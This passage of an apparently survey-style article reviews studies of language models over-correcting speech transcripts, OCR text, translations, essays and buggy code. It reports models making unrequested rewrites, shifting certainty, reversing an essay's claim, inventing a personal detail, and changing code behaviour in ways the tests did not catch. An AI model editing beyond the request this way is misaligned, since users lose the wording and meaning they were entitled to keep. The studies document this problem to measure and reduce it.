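Gemini also repaired more errors in the recogniser's output when it had access to the audio. This was true in all three collections, and on medical dictation repairs rose from 2.06% to 3.31% of the words. For example, Whisper had transcribed "seizure" as "see you soon", and Gemini restored the right word when it had the recording. A corrector without audio would have had little chance of guessing this, and the rule against deleting words forbade the change anyway. Some of the extra repairs may therefore be due to the more permissive prompt rather than the audio.

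When Gemini edited its own drafts, it fixed fewer errors and introduced fewer new ones if it also had the recording. For example, it corrected the misspelt drug name "forxa" to "forxiga" without the recording, presumably from general knowledge, but kept "forxa" when it had the recording. Kudryavtsev and colleagues suggest that the recording gave Gemini new evidence when it edited another program's transcript, but not when it edited a draft it had made from the same recording.

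The researchers cannot rule out a less favorable explanation, which is that Gemini may have transcribed the recording again without using its draft. They had set it to choose the most probable words each time, so a second transcript would closely resemble the first, with few errors added or corrected.

This explanation fits the recogniser's output less well. On the audiobooks, the recogniser had a WER of 7.29% and Gemini's own draft had 10.04%. Given both the recording and the recogniser's text, Gemini reached 5.64%, so it probably used both. Kudryavtsev and colleagues recommend paying to include the audio when the transcript comes from an independent recogniser.

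Added words hid the benefit of audio when Gemini corrected its own drafts of medical dictation. Counting only repairs and damage, the version with audio scored 0.98 points better. But the version without audio removed more added words, a difference of 1.08 points, so the overall scores were almost equal. Many of the added words were halves of split compounds such as "post operative", and others were hesitations. "Uh" appeared six times in the drafts and 14 times in the transcripts corrected with audio, because Gemini wrote down more of what the speakers said. The scorer counted these hesitations as errors, but they would have counted as repairs against a verbatim reference.

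The experiment does not isolate the effect of the audio, because the prompts also changed. This probably makes the result on damage more convincing, since Gemini did more damage without audio even though those prompts were stricter. The advantage of having audio persisted when the researchers added echo and background babble to 250 of the synthetic clips. At the loudest setting, the WER after Gemini edited its own drafts was 8.91% without audio and 6.02% with it, about the same gap as on the original clips.

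Voxtral-Small-24B, an open model, rarely made edits. Without audio, it improved between 1.5% and 3.8% of its own faulty drafts, compared with 24% to 28% for Gemini. With audio, it repaired more words in all six comparisons, but did less damage in three and more in the other three. Even with the recording available, OpenAI's GPT Audio raised the WER of the recogniser's output by more than eight points on two of the three collections, where it introduced errors into 21.3% and 31.4% of the error-free transcripts.

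Giving a model the audio is a promising way to reduce over-correction, but the model may still change words that were already right. The recording also can't show whether the user wants an "um" in the transcript.

### Free rewriting or a choice of five

Correction without audio has worked much better on West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers in the north of the Netherlands. Recognisers make many more mistakes in it than in English, so a corrector has more to repair. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 (November 2025) the five most probable transcripts of each recording and up to ten worked examples. To make sure the model was not recalling published text, they had four speakers read 203 sentences that were not available online.

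On these recordings, GPT-5.1 lowered the WER from 21.1% to 13.8%. It improved 54.9% of the sentences and made 7.5% of them worse. A conventional statistical language model, which predicts each word from the two before it, made 11.3% of them worse. On recordings from the public Common Voice collection, GPT-5.1 lowered the WER from 13.5% to 8.9%.

The 7.5% figure is not comparable with Gemini's break-rates because it is a share of all sentences, and nearly all of them must have contained errors before editing, given a WER of 21.1% and an average length of about 15 words. Hao and colleagues do not report how many error-free sentences GPT-5.1 spoiled. Their counts of individual errors are more informative. On Common Voice, GPT-5.1 removed 1,751 errors and introduced 422, or about one new error for every four removed. On the unpublished sentences, it removed 1,129 and introduced 222. It was least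 reliable in deciding whether a word belonged in the sentence.

Hao and colleagues also tried having GPT-5.1 pick the best of the five candidates instead of writing its own version, so it could not introduce a word that was in none of the candidates. On Common Voice, this method left 83.7% of the sentences unchanged, improved 13.6% and made only 2.7% worse. But the WER fell only to 12.1%, no better than with the statistical language model.

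Choosing the best candidate every time would have given 9.6%. Free rewriting did better because GPT-5.1 could supply words missing from all the candidates. In a sentence about twenty people at an information evening, it restored three words that none of the five candidates had right. When it had to choose, it picked a candidate with four of the nine words wrong. Choosing therefore makes most sense when the transcripts are already good or a wrong word could do serious harm. With poor transcripts, it gives up most of the benefit of free rewriting.

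The N-best list may be one reason GPT-5.1 did so well. According to Hao and colleagues, the 2023 paper in which Ma's team reported harm from correction also showed that ChatGPT could correct transcripts effectively when given such a list. But the list alone isn't enough. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, raised the WER on Common Voice from 13.5% to 14.4% when given the same candidates without examples. After training on Frisian, it left 97.3% of the sentences unchanged and lowered the WER by only 0.1 points.

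The Frisian speakers were reading prepared sentences, which makes the task safer than most real transcription. The prompt told GPT-5.1 to correct grammatical errors, which does little harm when the speaker is reading grammatical prose. In an interview, the same instruction would make over-correction more likely.

### Impaired, dialect and learner speech

The gains on Frisian might suggest that correction is most useful for speech that recognisers handle badly, and a study of Dutch speakers treated for oral cancer partly supports this. Surgery on the tongue or jaw can make speech less distinct, and a recogniser may then output a word that does not exist. *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer* (Folkertsma, Tienkamp and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo on transcripts of recordings from 11 patients. Each model received only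 one candidate transcript, with an instruction to repeat the sentence if it was already correct.

All three models lowered the average WER for every recogniser in the study. The largest improvements came with a recogniser that had no language model to filter out non-words. After training on other patients' speech, its WER was 36.1%, which GPT-4o reduced to 21.0%. This is much better than the early tests on single transcripts, but the study reports only totals, so we can't tell how much correct text the models damaged. The test sentences also included the fable of the North Wind and the Sun, a standard text in phonetics, and parts of it may have been in the models' training data.

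The Whisper results show that the number of errors in a transcript is not the only thing that determines how much a model can help. The original Whisper had a WER of 21.7% on the patients' speech, and a version trained on such speech had 19.6%. Correction reduced the original's WER by about 5% in relative terms and the trained version's by 19%. The kind of error must matter too, although Folkertsma and colleagues did not establish which kinds were easier to fix.

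Whether correction damages a transcript of someone with dysarthria, a condition that weakens control of the muscles used in speech, can depend on the measure. *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that in an earlier competition, correction sometimes improved a score for meaning while raising the WER, and that averages over the test set hid such differences. A listener who wants to understand a request may welcome an edit that makes the meaning more accurate, even if it raises the WER.

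Research on dialect speech gives reasons to expect damage but little evidence of how often it happens. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six open models it tested favoured Standard American English, even when the user was writing in African American English, and that grammatical features were the strongest trigger. The test material came from tweets, so the results may not apply to transcripts. For Arabic dialects, *NADI 2026* (2026), the report of a shared speech-processing task, calls correction by language models "comparatively unexplored".

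In some dialects, the speech recogniser introduces errors before a language model edits the transcript. *SHAMS* (2026), a benchmark of Levantine Arabic, finds that recognisers designed for Modern Standard Arabic often replace dialect forms with their standard equivalents, probably because their training data paired dialect speech with standard captions. A corrector without the audio would receive a fluent standard sentence with no sign of the error.

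Learners' speech presents a similar difficulty. In the Spanish lessons that Kellert and colleagues studied, the most accurate recogniser had a WER of 22.87% on learners' speech and 12.80% on instructors'. The learners' transcripts therefore have more errors for a model to repair, but they also contain more non-standard forms that it is likely to "correct" by mistake. Kellert and colleagues tested recognisers rather than correctors, so their results do not show which effect is larger.

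### How accurate is too accurate to correct?

The clearest evidence on input quality comes from *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026), which reused the HyPoradise recordings. The researchers gave MiniMax-M3, an open model with about 428 billion parameters, Whisper's five best candidate transcripts and no worked examples. The table lists the recordings by how accurate Whisper's first choice was.

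| Recordings | WER before correction | WER after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Audiobooks, harder | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| TED talks | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Business news | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Air-travel queries | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Speech in noisy places | 9.9% | 9.7% |
| BBC programmes | 11.7% | 11.1% |
| Accented English | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Interviews in African American English | 25.6% | 25.1% |

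Correction raised the word error rate on all four sets where it started below 5% and lowered it on the five where it started above 7%. On business news, 64% of the word changes damaged a correct word.

Much of that damage probably came from differences in convention. MiniMax-M3 tended to contract "home is" to "home's" and to write numbers and names in its own style, while the reference spelled the numbers out. A reader might not mind, though a contraction would be wrong in a verbatim transcript. Yang and colleagues had the model write a short file of rules based on its own scored mistakes, mostly about what to leave unchanged. With these rules in the prompt, the share of harmful changes on business news fell to 35%, and the WER ended at 4.3%, below where it started.

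The Frisian results point to a similar threshold. On Common Voice, GPT-5.1 removed about 45% of the errors and introduced about 1.7 new ones for every 100 correct words. If both rates stayed the same on cleaner transcripts, the errors removed and introduced would cancel out at a WER of about 4%. The same calculation for the unpublished sentences gives about 5%. The agreement with the table may be partly luck, since the model and language are different and the rates would not stay exactly the same.

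A high starting error rate does not guarantee a gain either. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, on speech with loud background noise, correction raised the WER from 14.5% to 14.8%. The interviews in African American English, a test of just 100 utterances, had the most errors of any set in the table but improved by only half a point. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between the starting error rate and the share of the possible improvement that their method achieves, but the figures in their table give only about 0.2.

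A better model may be able to correct cleaner transcripts safely. Yang and colleagues also tried the February 2026 version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 utterances from each of four sets. Without the file of rules, it lowered the WER on both audiobook sets, where MiniMax-M3 had raised it, but it still raised the WER on business news from 5.3% to 6.1%. On the clean audiobooks, the drop from 1.9% to 1.7% is about four words, too few to show that the threshold has moved. Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 are the newest correctors in any of the studies here, so the break-rates of the strongest models of December 2026 are unknown.

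On this evidence, a text-only corrector is a poor choice for clear English speech when the recogniser already gets more than 95% of the words right. It is a much better choice for read speech in a language like Frisian, if the model is strong and receives several candidates. When WER is between about 5% and 15%, results vary so much that users would need to test the model on some of their own recordings. For conversations in a dialect or by learners, a lower WER would not be enough to justify correction, because the model could achieve it while standardising the forms that the transcript was meant to preserve.

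## Does editing push a text toward formal written style?

Studies from 2026 suggest that language models tend to move a text towards polished written prose when they improve or rewrite it. In a transcript, this could consistently make speakers sound like somebody else, whereas random changes to correct wording would only make the transcript less accurate. A count of damaged words does not distinguish between the two. It is less clear how much models shift the style when someone asks only for corrections, and whether the meaning changes too.

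### Personal stories before and after

In March 2026, van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of oral histories. Each model received every story with three prompts, which asked it to improve the story while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, or just to rewrite it. The table shows how eight of the 13 style markers changed under the first prompt, averaged across the models.

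| Marker | Change |
|---|---|
| Contractions | −31.4% |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% |
| Function words | −8.4% |
| Average word length | +8.5% |
| Emotion words | +14.4% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +52.7% |
| Commas | +66.6% |
| Dashes | +325.7% |

Some of these percentages make the changes sound larger than they would look on the page. The average story went from about 8 commas to 13. Dashes were rare originally, so most stories still had few, though the share with at least one rose from 26% to 72%.

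All 13 markers moved in the same direction for all three models, but the models differed greatly in how far they moved them. Van Nuenen measured the changes with Cohen's d, on which 0.2 is conventionally a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Ignoring direction, the average change across the markers was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. The models that changed the markers more also left the stories harder to recognise. Using letter patterns and word length, van Nuenen could match 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites to the right original, compared with 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Guessing would have matched 0.3%.

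In one of the stories, the chief financial officer of a health insurer talks about making "projections on what healthcare costs are gonna be". Told only to rewrite the story, Gemini changed this to "accurately forecasting healthcare costs". The speaker also says of the profession that "you really develop some unique skills". In Gemini's version, the profession's demands equip you with "a highly specialized and unique skill set". A reader would probably recognize the original as speech but take Gemini's version for text from a company's careers page.

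The models seem to push text toward the style of a polished personal essay, in which the narrator has already worked out what the events meant. The rewrites had more emotion words, abstract nouns and phrases of hindsight such as "looking back", and fewer connectives such as "because". "Formal" is not quite the right word for this style, because formal writing does not usually contain more emotion words than casual writing.

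A user who asks for an improved or rewritten story has asked for new wording, so these changes are not necessarily over-correction. Human editors might make much the same changes, but van Nuenen did not test any. Still, models asked only to rewrite, with no mention of polish, moved every marker in the same direction as models asked to improve, with an average effect of 1.16 for rewriting and 1.11 for improving. Changing the setting for how random the output is also made little difference. The models appear to have a default style that they use when the user does not specify one.

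A larger study, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026), found a less uniform pattern. It analysed 273,420 versions of 1,000 human-written texts, edited by three open models. The original texts came from Wikipedia, Reddit and three other sources. Texts that models wrote from scratch had a much more varied vocabulary than human writing and used words more evenly. Editing increased variety only slightly and made word use slightly less even. How easily a classifier could detect the editing depended on the model, the kind of edit and the amount of text changed.

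The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Shan and colleagues used 31 prompts, some with opposite aims, such as adding detail and being concise, while Van Nuenen used three that all invited a complete rewrite. Shan and colleagues did not count contractions or first-person pronouns, so their results do not contradict the losses in the table. They also tested older models, including Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. The uniform drift is therefore better established for open-ended requests than for editing in general.

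### What happened to the oral histories

The oral histories are the part of van Nuenen's collection most relevant to transcript editing. The effect on their contractions was −1.15, compared with −0.53 for the Reddit posts and −0.11 for the written recollections. The starting rates only partly fit the obvious explanation, which is that the models pull every text towards the same style and so change texts closer to speech the most. The Reddit posts started with about a fifth more contractions than the oral histories, so by this explanation they should have lost the most.

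The paper's supplement also differs somewhat, describing the effects on oral histories as intermediate, with a loss of contractions comparable to that in Reddit posts. In a breakdown for GPT-5.4 alone, contractions became more common in the Reddit posts and the recollections, and less common only in the oral histories. The oral histories lost contractions in every version of the analysis, but it is uncertain whether they lost more than other informal texts did.

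These transcripts were probably tidier than verbatim ones before the models received them. Van Nuenen suggests that the transcribers may have normalised some features of speech. A verbatim transcript would also contain fillers and repetitions, which none of the 13 markers counts directly. The same prompts might therefore change a verbatim transcript more than these figures indicate.

The loss of contractions matters because people seem to regard them as part of how they sound. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited a language model's drafts to match their own style, and the edited texts had five times as many contractions. Even with no source text to edit, every model tested in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) produced conversation that was less "involved" than real conversation. Linguists use this term for language that is personal and interactive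 rather than packed with information.

### Asking the model to keep the author's voice

The natural remedy is to tell the model to preserve the author's voice. The table shows how much this instruction reduced the average effect across the 13 markers.

| Model (March 2026) | Improve | Rewrite | Improve, preserving voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
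| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| Average | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

Telling the models to preserve the voice cut the average effect by 32%, but about 85% of the markers still moved in the same direction as before. The choice of model made more difference than the instruction. GPT-5.4 changed the style less without the instruction than Claude or Gemini did with it.

Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. This fits some of the results, since the instruction roughly halved the growth in emotion words and word length but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10% to 15%. It does not fit others. The instruction cut the loss of contractions and of clauses describing actions and perceptions to about zero, but it reduced the hindsight phrases that models add by only a third.

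The result for contractions is encouraging, but it is an average. GPT-5.4 and Claude used slightly more contractions than the original authors. A model can get close to the original total by removing some contractions and adding others, and in a transcript both changes would be errors.

Asking a model to preserve the author's voice can also backfire. One author wrote about messaging a stranger who seemed to be in distress. Given this instruction, Claude added the line "Something inside me shifted" and a passage about an "almost instinctive need" to see other people doing well. It seems to have treated voice as something to perform. Across the whole collection, the instruction made Claude's rewrites more alike. The stories became less varied on 45 of 58 measures of style under the ordinary request to improve them, and on 55 under the request to preserve voice. An overall measure of similarity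 between rewrites changed little for the other two models.

None of these prompts included an instruction to leave correct wording alone. They therefore test whether a model can rewrite someone's text without changing how that person sounds, which is harder than correcting mistakes.

### Students and models revise the same essays

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, March 2026) compares revisions by LLMs with revisions by people. It uses 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare the models' second drafts with the students' own.

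The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. When the researchers asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%. In the "minimal edits" condition, they still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. As in van Nuenen's study, the language became both more impersonal and more emotional. General revisions contained more positive and more negative words.

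The "minimal" result is not strong evidence of over-correction, because the models were not told to make minimal edits. The paper's main text describes the condition as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt in the appendix is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits only the length. The result therefore supports van Nuenen's finding about rewriting but shows little about what models do when told to change as little as possible.

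The expert comments create a second difficulty because they covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A model that received them with a request to revise the grammar had conflicting instructions. Abdulhai and colleagues also ran the models without the comments, which helps to separate the two problems. The table shows how much word frequencies differed between the first drafts and the revised essays. A score of 0 means no difference, and the students' own revisions scored about 0.2 to 0.3.

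| Request | With expert comments | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| "Minimal" (rewrite at a similar length) | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.59 and 0.60 (two models) |
| Revise for grammar | 0.32 to 0.48 | 0.19 to 0.28 |

Removing the comments made almost no difference to the "minimal" runs, so the word "rewrite" probably caused most of the change. Claude Haiku replaced more vocabulary under the "minimal" prompt than under the general revision prompt, where it scored 0.48. In the grammar runs, by contrast, removing the comments lowered each model's score by a third or more.

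In the grammar runs without comments, which are this study's closest test of ordinary correction, the models changed the vocabulary about as much as the students did, although the models were supposed to be fixing grammar and the students were revising their arguments. That looks like too much, but the essays contained real mistakes and nobody corrected only the grammar by hand, so it is impossible to say how much of the change was unnecessary.

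All three models were among their companies' smaller, cheaper ones, and the paper identifies its Claude Haiku model inconsistently, as both 3.5 and 4.5. Larger models may follow a request for grammar corrections more closely. When asked to rewrite, the larger models in van Nuenen's study still showed the drift, although GPT-5.4 limited it.

### Does the meaning change too?

Van Nuenen took the embedding scores as a sign that the rewrites had mainly changed form, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models change what people meant to say. Both rely partly on a small embedding model called MiniLM, but Van Nuenen used a randomly chosen story as the baseline, while Abdulhai and colleagues used the student's own revision. They found that a model's revision moved an essay further than the student's did, and that the models moved nearly all the essays in the same direction.

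Both findings can be true, because an essay can stay on its subject and still change more than it would have if a student had edited it. Embeddings reflect wording as well as content, so some of the shift that Abdulhai and colleagues call semantic may come from the same change in style.

The size of the shift also depends heavily on the request. Without the expert comments, the "minimal" prompt moved the essays by 0.347 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.240 for GPT-5-mini, on a map that reduces the embeddings to two dimensions. The request to revise grammar moved them by only 0.039 and 0.051. This suggests that asking only for corrections changes the content much less than the paper's general conclusion implies, although a few claims could still be badly altered even when the average shift is small.

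In one example, a student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars" because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked to edit the grammar, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". These changes made the tentative conclusion firm and reversed the reason for it. The edited sentence contradicts itself, since America would have little reason to wait if the benefits were at least as large as the drawbacks.

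Another student concluded that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help", and kept this sentence unchanged in the second draft. GPT-5-mini's grammar edit weakened the claim, so that the cars were only "likely" to be a hindrance on balance, and only "in the near term". The edit under the "minimal" prompt weakened it to the claim that they "present serious trade-offs".

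The expert comments may have caused some of the changes in these examples. The second student and GPT-5-mini, in its grammar edit, both added a passage about what a hacker could do to a car, which suggests that an expert had asked for one and that the request was included in the model's input. Comments could also explain a more cautious conclusion, but they can hardly explain a reversed comparison.

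The students changed their arguments as well. One first draft weighed both sides and ended with the writer feeling wary of self-driving cars. The second draft argued from the start against making them popular and added points about lost jobs and inattentive passengers, yet it kept much of the original text word for word. Because an argument can change a lot with little rewording, distance between drafts is a poor guide to which editor changed the message more. The important difference is that the students were entitled to change their own minds, whereas GPT-5-mini was not entitled to add, in its "minimal" revision of the same essay, that a friend's car accident "has haunted me", which the student had never said.

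Abdulhai and colleagues do not count how many of the 86 essays ended up with a different conclusion, so these examples show that this can happen but not how often. The paper reports a rise of nearly 70% in the share of essays that took no side, but in a separate experiment. There, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and those with access to GPT-4o-mini decided how much to use it. The rise occurred among people who had the model generate much of the text, so it is weak evidence about editing.

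Van Nuenen's own examples also contain changes of meaning. The financial officer advises, "I wouldn't just shut yourself off to those opportunities." Gemini's version is "I urge you never to close yourself off to the unknown", which is more forceful and broader in scope. Similarity scores are poor at detecting changes in the force of a statement. *MindCopilot* (2026) gives the example of removing "some studies suggest", which leaves the topic intact but presents a tentative claim as a fact.

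### Changes in certainty

Directly testing for one kind of change gives a clearer answer than measuring overall similarity. To test whether models keep a statement's degree of certainty, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models, most of them small, paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether either one in each pair of source and paraphrase sounded more certain, without being told which was which.

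GPT-5.4-nano changed the certainty of scientific findings in 37.5% of its paraphrases and Llama 3.3 in 64.0%, with the other models in between. For radiology sentences, the range was 24% to 38%. In one case, a radiologist had named a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and Qwen3 presented it as the explanation. Most models made statements more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain.

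The exact rates are uncertain because people often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. Agreement among the human annotators was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini matched the annotators' average view better than a typical single annotator did, so the general tendency is more credible than any one percentage. The models were also paraphrasing, which changes much more wording than correction does.

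The tendency still matters for transcripts, where "I think" or "it may have been" can be the most important part of an answer. Repeated editing can make it worse. Belem and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A transcript cleaned several times might be at similar risk.

Rewriting can also make a changed claim harder to detect. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one altered claim in each of 80 passages, such as "exactly 1.5 percent" where the source had "roughly". Four language models then judged whether each passage still had the same meaning, once with only the planted change and once with the text around the altered sentence also reworded. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages in the first case and 60 of 77 in the second. Across the four models, the rate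 of wrong approvals rose by 23 to 60 percentage points.

The rewording probably introduced other changes too, since a check of 24 rewritten passages found a possible further shift in 20. But these changes would have given the judges more reason to reject the passages, so they do not explain why the judges approved more of them. In one case, DeepSeek flagged the change from "often" to "always" but labelled it minor and approved the passage.

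Giving the judges a short checklist of changes to look for, in certainty, frequency and scope, eliminated most of the wrong approvals. Three of the judges then approved at most one altered passage each, but Gemma 4 still approved 19 of 80. Kaliutau did not test how often the checklist led the judges to reject good paraphrases. The experiment suggests that a change of style can do harm even when most of the content survives, because a checker is more likely to miss a change in meaning when the model has replaced more of the wording.

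## Does the same happen with scans, translations and code?

Language models also make needless changes to scanned pages, translations and computer programs. The evidence is clearest for code, because researchers can plant a bug in a working program and know exactly how small the right edit is.

### Scanned historical text

Libraries have turned millions of old newspaper pages into text with optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads the letters in an image. Much of that text contains misread letters, and few institutions can afford to process the images again. In April 2026, Ehrmann and colleagues ran the HIPE-OCRepair competition, which tested whether language models could repair such text without the page images.

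The texts came from newspapers and books in English, French and German, printed between the 17th and 20th centuries. Most were a paragraph or a page long. The teams were also given each text's language and, for some texts, the publication's date and title. The organisers left out texts with more than 15% of the characters wrong. The recogniser made so few mistakes on one group of German books that the organisers degraded the page images to create two noisier sets alongside the clean one.

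Systems had to restore the intended words without adding content or guessing at ambiguous passages. The organisers also scored a baseline that left every text unchanged. The table gives the best result for each team that covered all eight test sets. The error rate is the character match error rate, and the preference score is the share of texts that improved minus the share that got worse.

| Team | Method | Error rate | Preference score |
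|---|---|---|---|
| National Library of France and Mistral AI | Mistral Small 3, trained further on historical documents and then on corrections | 0.50% | 0.90 |
| British Library | DeepSeek and Gemma 3, with instructions only | 1.06% | 0.70 |
| L3i, University of La Rochelle | Qwen3-14B, trained on the competition's examples | 1.76% | 0.36 |
| Baseline | No correction | 2.26% | 0 |

All three teams beat the baseline, so correcting without the image can work well. Training on corrections did not guarantee a good result, since L3i's trained model finished behind the British Library's models, which had no such training. The winning team also used an automatic judge, which flagged 42% of the corrections as suspicious because of invented text, missing text or over-correction. Letting the model retry up to three times reduced the share flagged to 6%.

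A fourth team, Zakaria-ENSIAS from Morocco, skipped one of the German sets. It used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and told it to keep the historical spelling. On the French texts its preference score was 0.60, so it improved far more texts than it harmed. Yet the error rate rose from 1.76% to 1.85%, so the harm to some texts outweighed the improvement in the others.

The same model did much worse on the cleanest German set, where only 0.40% of the characters were originally wrong. The HIPE-OCRepair score table shows that it raised the error rate to 1.14%. Its preference score was −0.83, which means that among the 30 pages, those that got worse outnumbered those that improved by 25. The best system only lowered the rate on this set to 0.29%, whereas on the noisiest version of the German books the best system cut it from 5.46% to 0.82%.

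Correcting a clean scanned page risks making it worse, as with a clean transcript, because there are so few errors to fix. At an error rate of 0.40%, a page of 2,000 characters has eight wrong characters. A model that fixed all eight but modernised the spelling of nine words would leave the page with more errors than it started with.

A 19th-century German book might have "Thür" for "door", where a modern one has "Tür". Changing "Thür" to "Tür" counts as an error because the page is a historical source, and a reader may want to know how people wrote at the time. The competition's reference texts replace obsolete letter shapes, such as the long s, but keep historical word forms. Modern spelling could help someone searching an archive for "Tür", though a search engine can match both spellings without altering the text.

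Models sometimes change more than spelling. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), a model replaced the correct Latin word "possessores" with the Spanish "poseedores". Every digitisation method in that study scored worse overall after a language model corrected its output, and the study advises against such correction when scholars need the original text. The competition's results are more encouraging, but the winning model had trained on about 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of historical documents, and the scoring ignored capitals and punctuation.

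### Translations

*Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, May 2026) directly compares how humans and models edit the same drafts. Professional translators had put 960 English passages into 54 languages, and human post-editors had then revised the translations. The researchers gave the unrevised drafts to six open models from the Qwen 3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 4 families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Each model also received the English original and the rest of the document, and was asked to post-edit the translation "if necessary to improve its quality".

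Among drafts that scored well on an automatic measure, the human editors changed 52.2% and the models changed 87% to 99%. The gap appeared in every kind of text. On translated speech transcripts, for example, the human editors changed 67% of the drafts and the models changed more than 99%. On social media posts, the human editors changed 41% and the models about 90% or more.

The paper also states that the human editors altered 42.8% of all the drafts. This cannot be right, because the good drafts they altered already make up about 45% of the total. The 42.8% may be the share they left unchanged.

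Marmonier and colleagues measured how literal each draft was by comparing its words, grammar and meaning with the English. Human editors were slightly more likely to change a literal draft, while every model was more likely to change a free, idiomatic one. When the models did change a draft, though, most of them usually made it freer, as the human editors did.

These tendencies were weak. The correlation between how literal a draft was and whether an editor changed it was 0.03 for humans and between −0.07 and −0.11 for the models, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The stronger finding is that the models changed nearly every draft, so how literal a draft was made little difference to whether they left it alone.

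It is harder to say how many of the changes were unwanted. The prompt asked for better quality, which could reasonably include fluency edits. A passage with one new comma also counts the same as one rewritten from beginning to end. Some of the heavy editing seems to have helped. With reasoning switched on, the largest Gemma model changed 94% of the good drafts, yet improved the average score across all drafts from 3.02 to 2.76 on an automatic measure of translation errors, where lower is better. The Qwen and Olmo models made the average score worse.

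The comparison therefore shows that these models edit much less selectively than people do, but not that 87% to 99% of their edits were over-corrections. It also doesn't show whether larger models would be more selective, or whether these models would be if the prompt asked them to change only clear errors.

### Code that passes its tests

In code, researchers can measure needless editing without relying on an annotator's taste. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two bugs in each of 400 short, working Python functions, for example by changing a comparison or the limits of a list, and checked that each function then failed its tests. The minimal fix was to undo those changes. In half of the functions this meant editing a single token, such as an operator or name, and it never took more than two lines.

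One of the bugs could be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including checks on the input and code to handle missing values. Its version passed the same five tests as the minimal fix, so none of the additions were needed to pass them. Among the models that always passed these tests, the typical number of added lines ranged from two to 60, and the newest models did not always add the fewest.

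The study, published in September 2026, used three measures. The first was the share of functions that passed their tests after one attempt. The second was the excess edit distance, which compares the size of the model's edit with that of the minimal fix:

excess = d(model's version, buggy version) − d(minimal fix, buggy version)

Here d is the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. If a function has 100 tokens, and the minimal fix replaces one while the model replaces 20, the excess is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. The third measure, added cognitive complexity, counts new branches and nesting that make code harder to follow.

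When the models were asked only to fix the function, the average excess was 0.195, about the same as in that example. GPT-5.5 on its high reasoning setting fixed 82.3% of the functions but had an excess of 0.299, more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. Opus also had a high success rate with small edits, so a model can be good at repair without making large rewrites. When the models were also asked to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell to 0.131 and the success rate rose by 2.3 percentage points.

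Models were most successful at fixing wrong limits on a slice (a section taken from a list), but they also made the most excess changes when fixing these bugs, so difficulty does not explain the large rewrites. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such a small mistake can look like a sign of wider problems. Of 530 especially large rewrites that passed the tests, 64% added general safety checks or fallbacks and 63% replaced the way the function processed its data. More seriously, 35% changed what the function returned or what else it did, which the tests did not detect.

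Some of the extra changes may have been reasonable. In a check of 100 large rewrites, an annotator judged that 82% of those with a clear answer contained unnecessary edits, while the rest were valid alternative fixes. Three experienced programmers also compared pairs of working fixes without knowing which model had written them. When a majority found one fix easier to review, it was the one with the smaller excess 95% of the time. The measure therefore seems to reflect how hard a fix is to review, at least for short functions.

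### Training models to make smaller fixes

Zhu and colleagues then tried to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make minimal edits. They compared four methods on the kinds of bug used in training and on 20 new kinds:

- Supervised fine-tuning showed the model buggy programs with their minimal fixes and trained it to reproduce the fixes.
- A second version of fine-tuning used the model's own working fixes, keeping only those with the smallest edits.
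- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model to prefer its smallest working fix to its largest.
- Reinforcement learning had the model attempt each repair 16 times and rewarded attempts that passed the tests with little excess editing.

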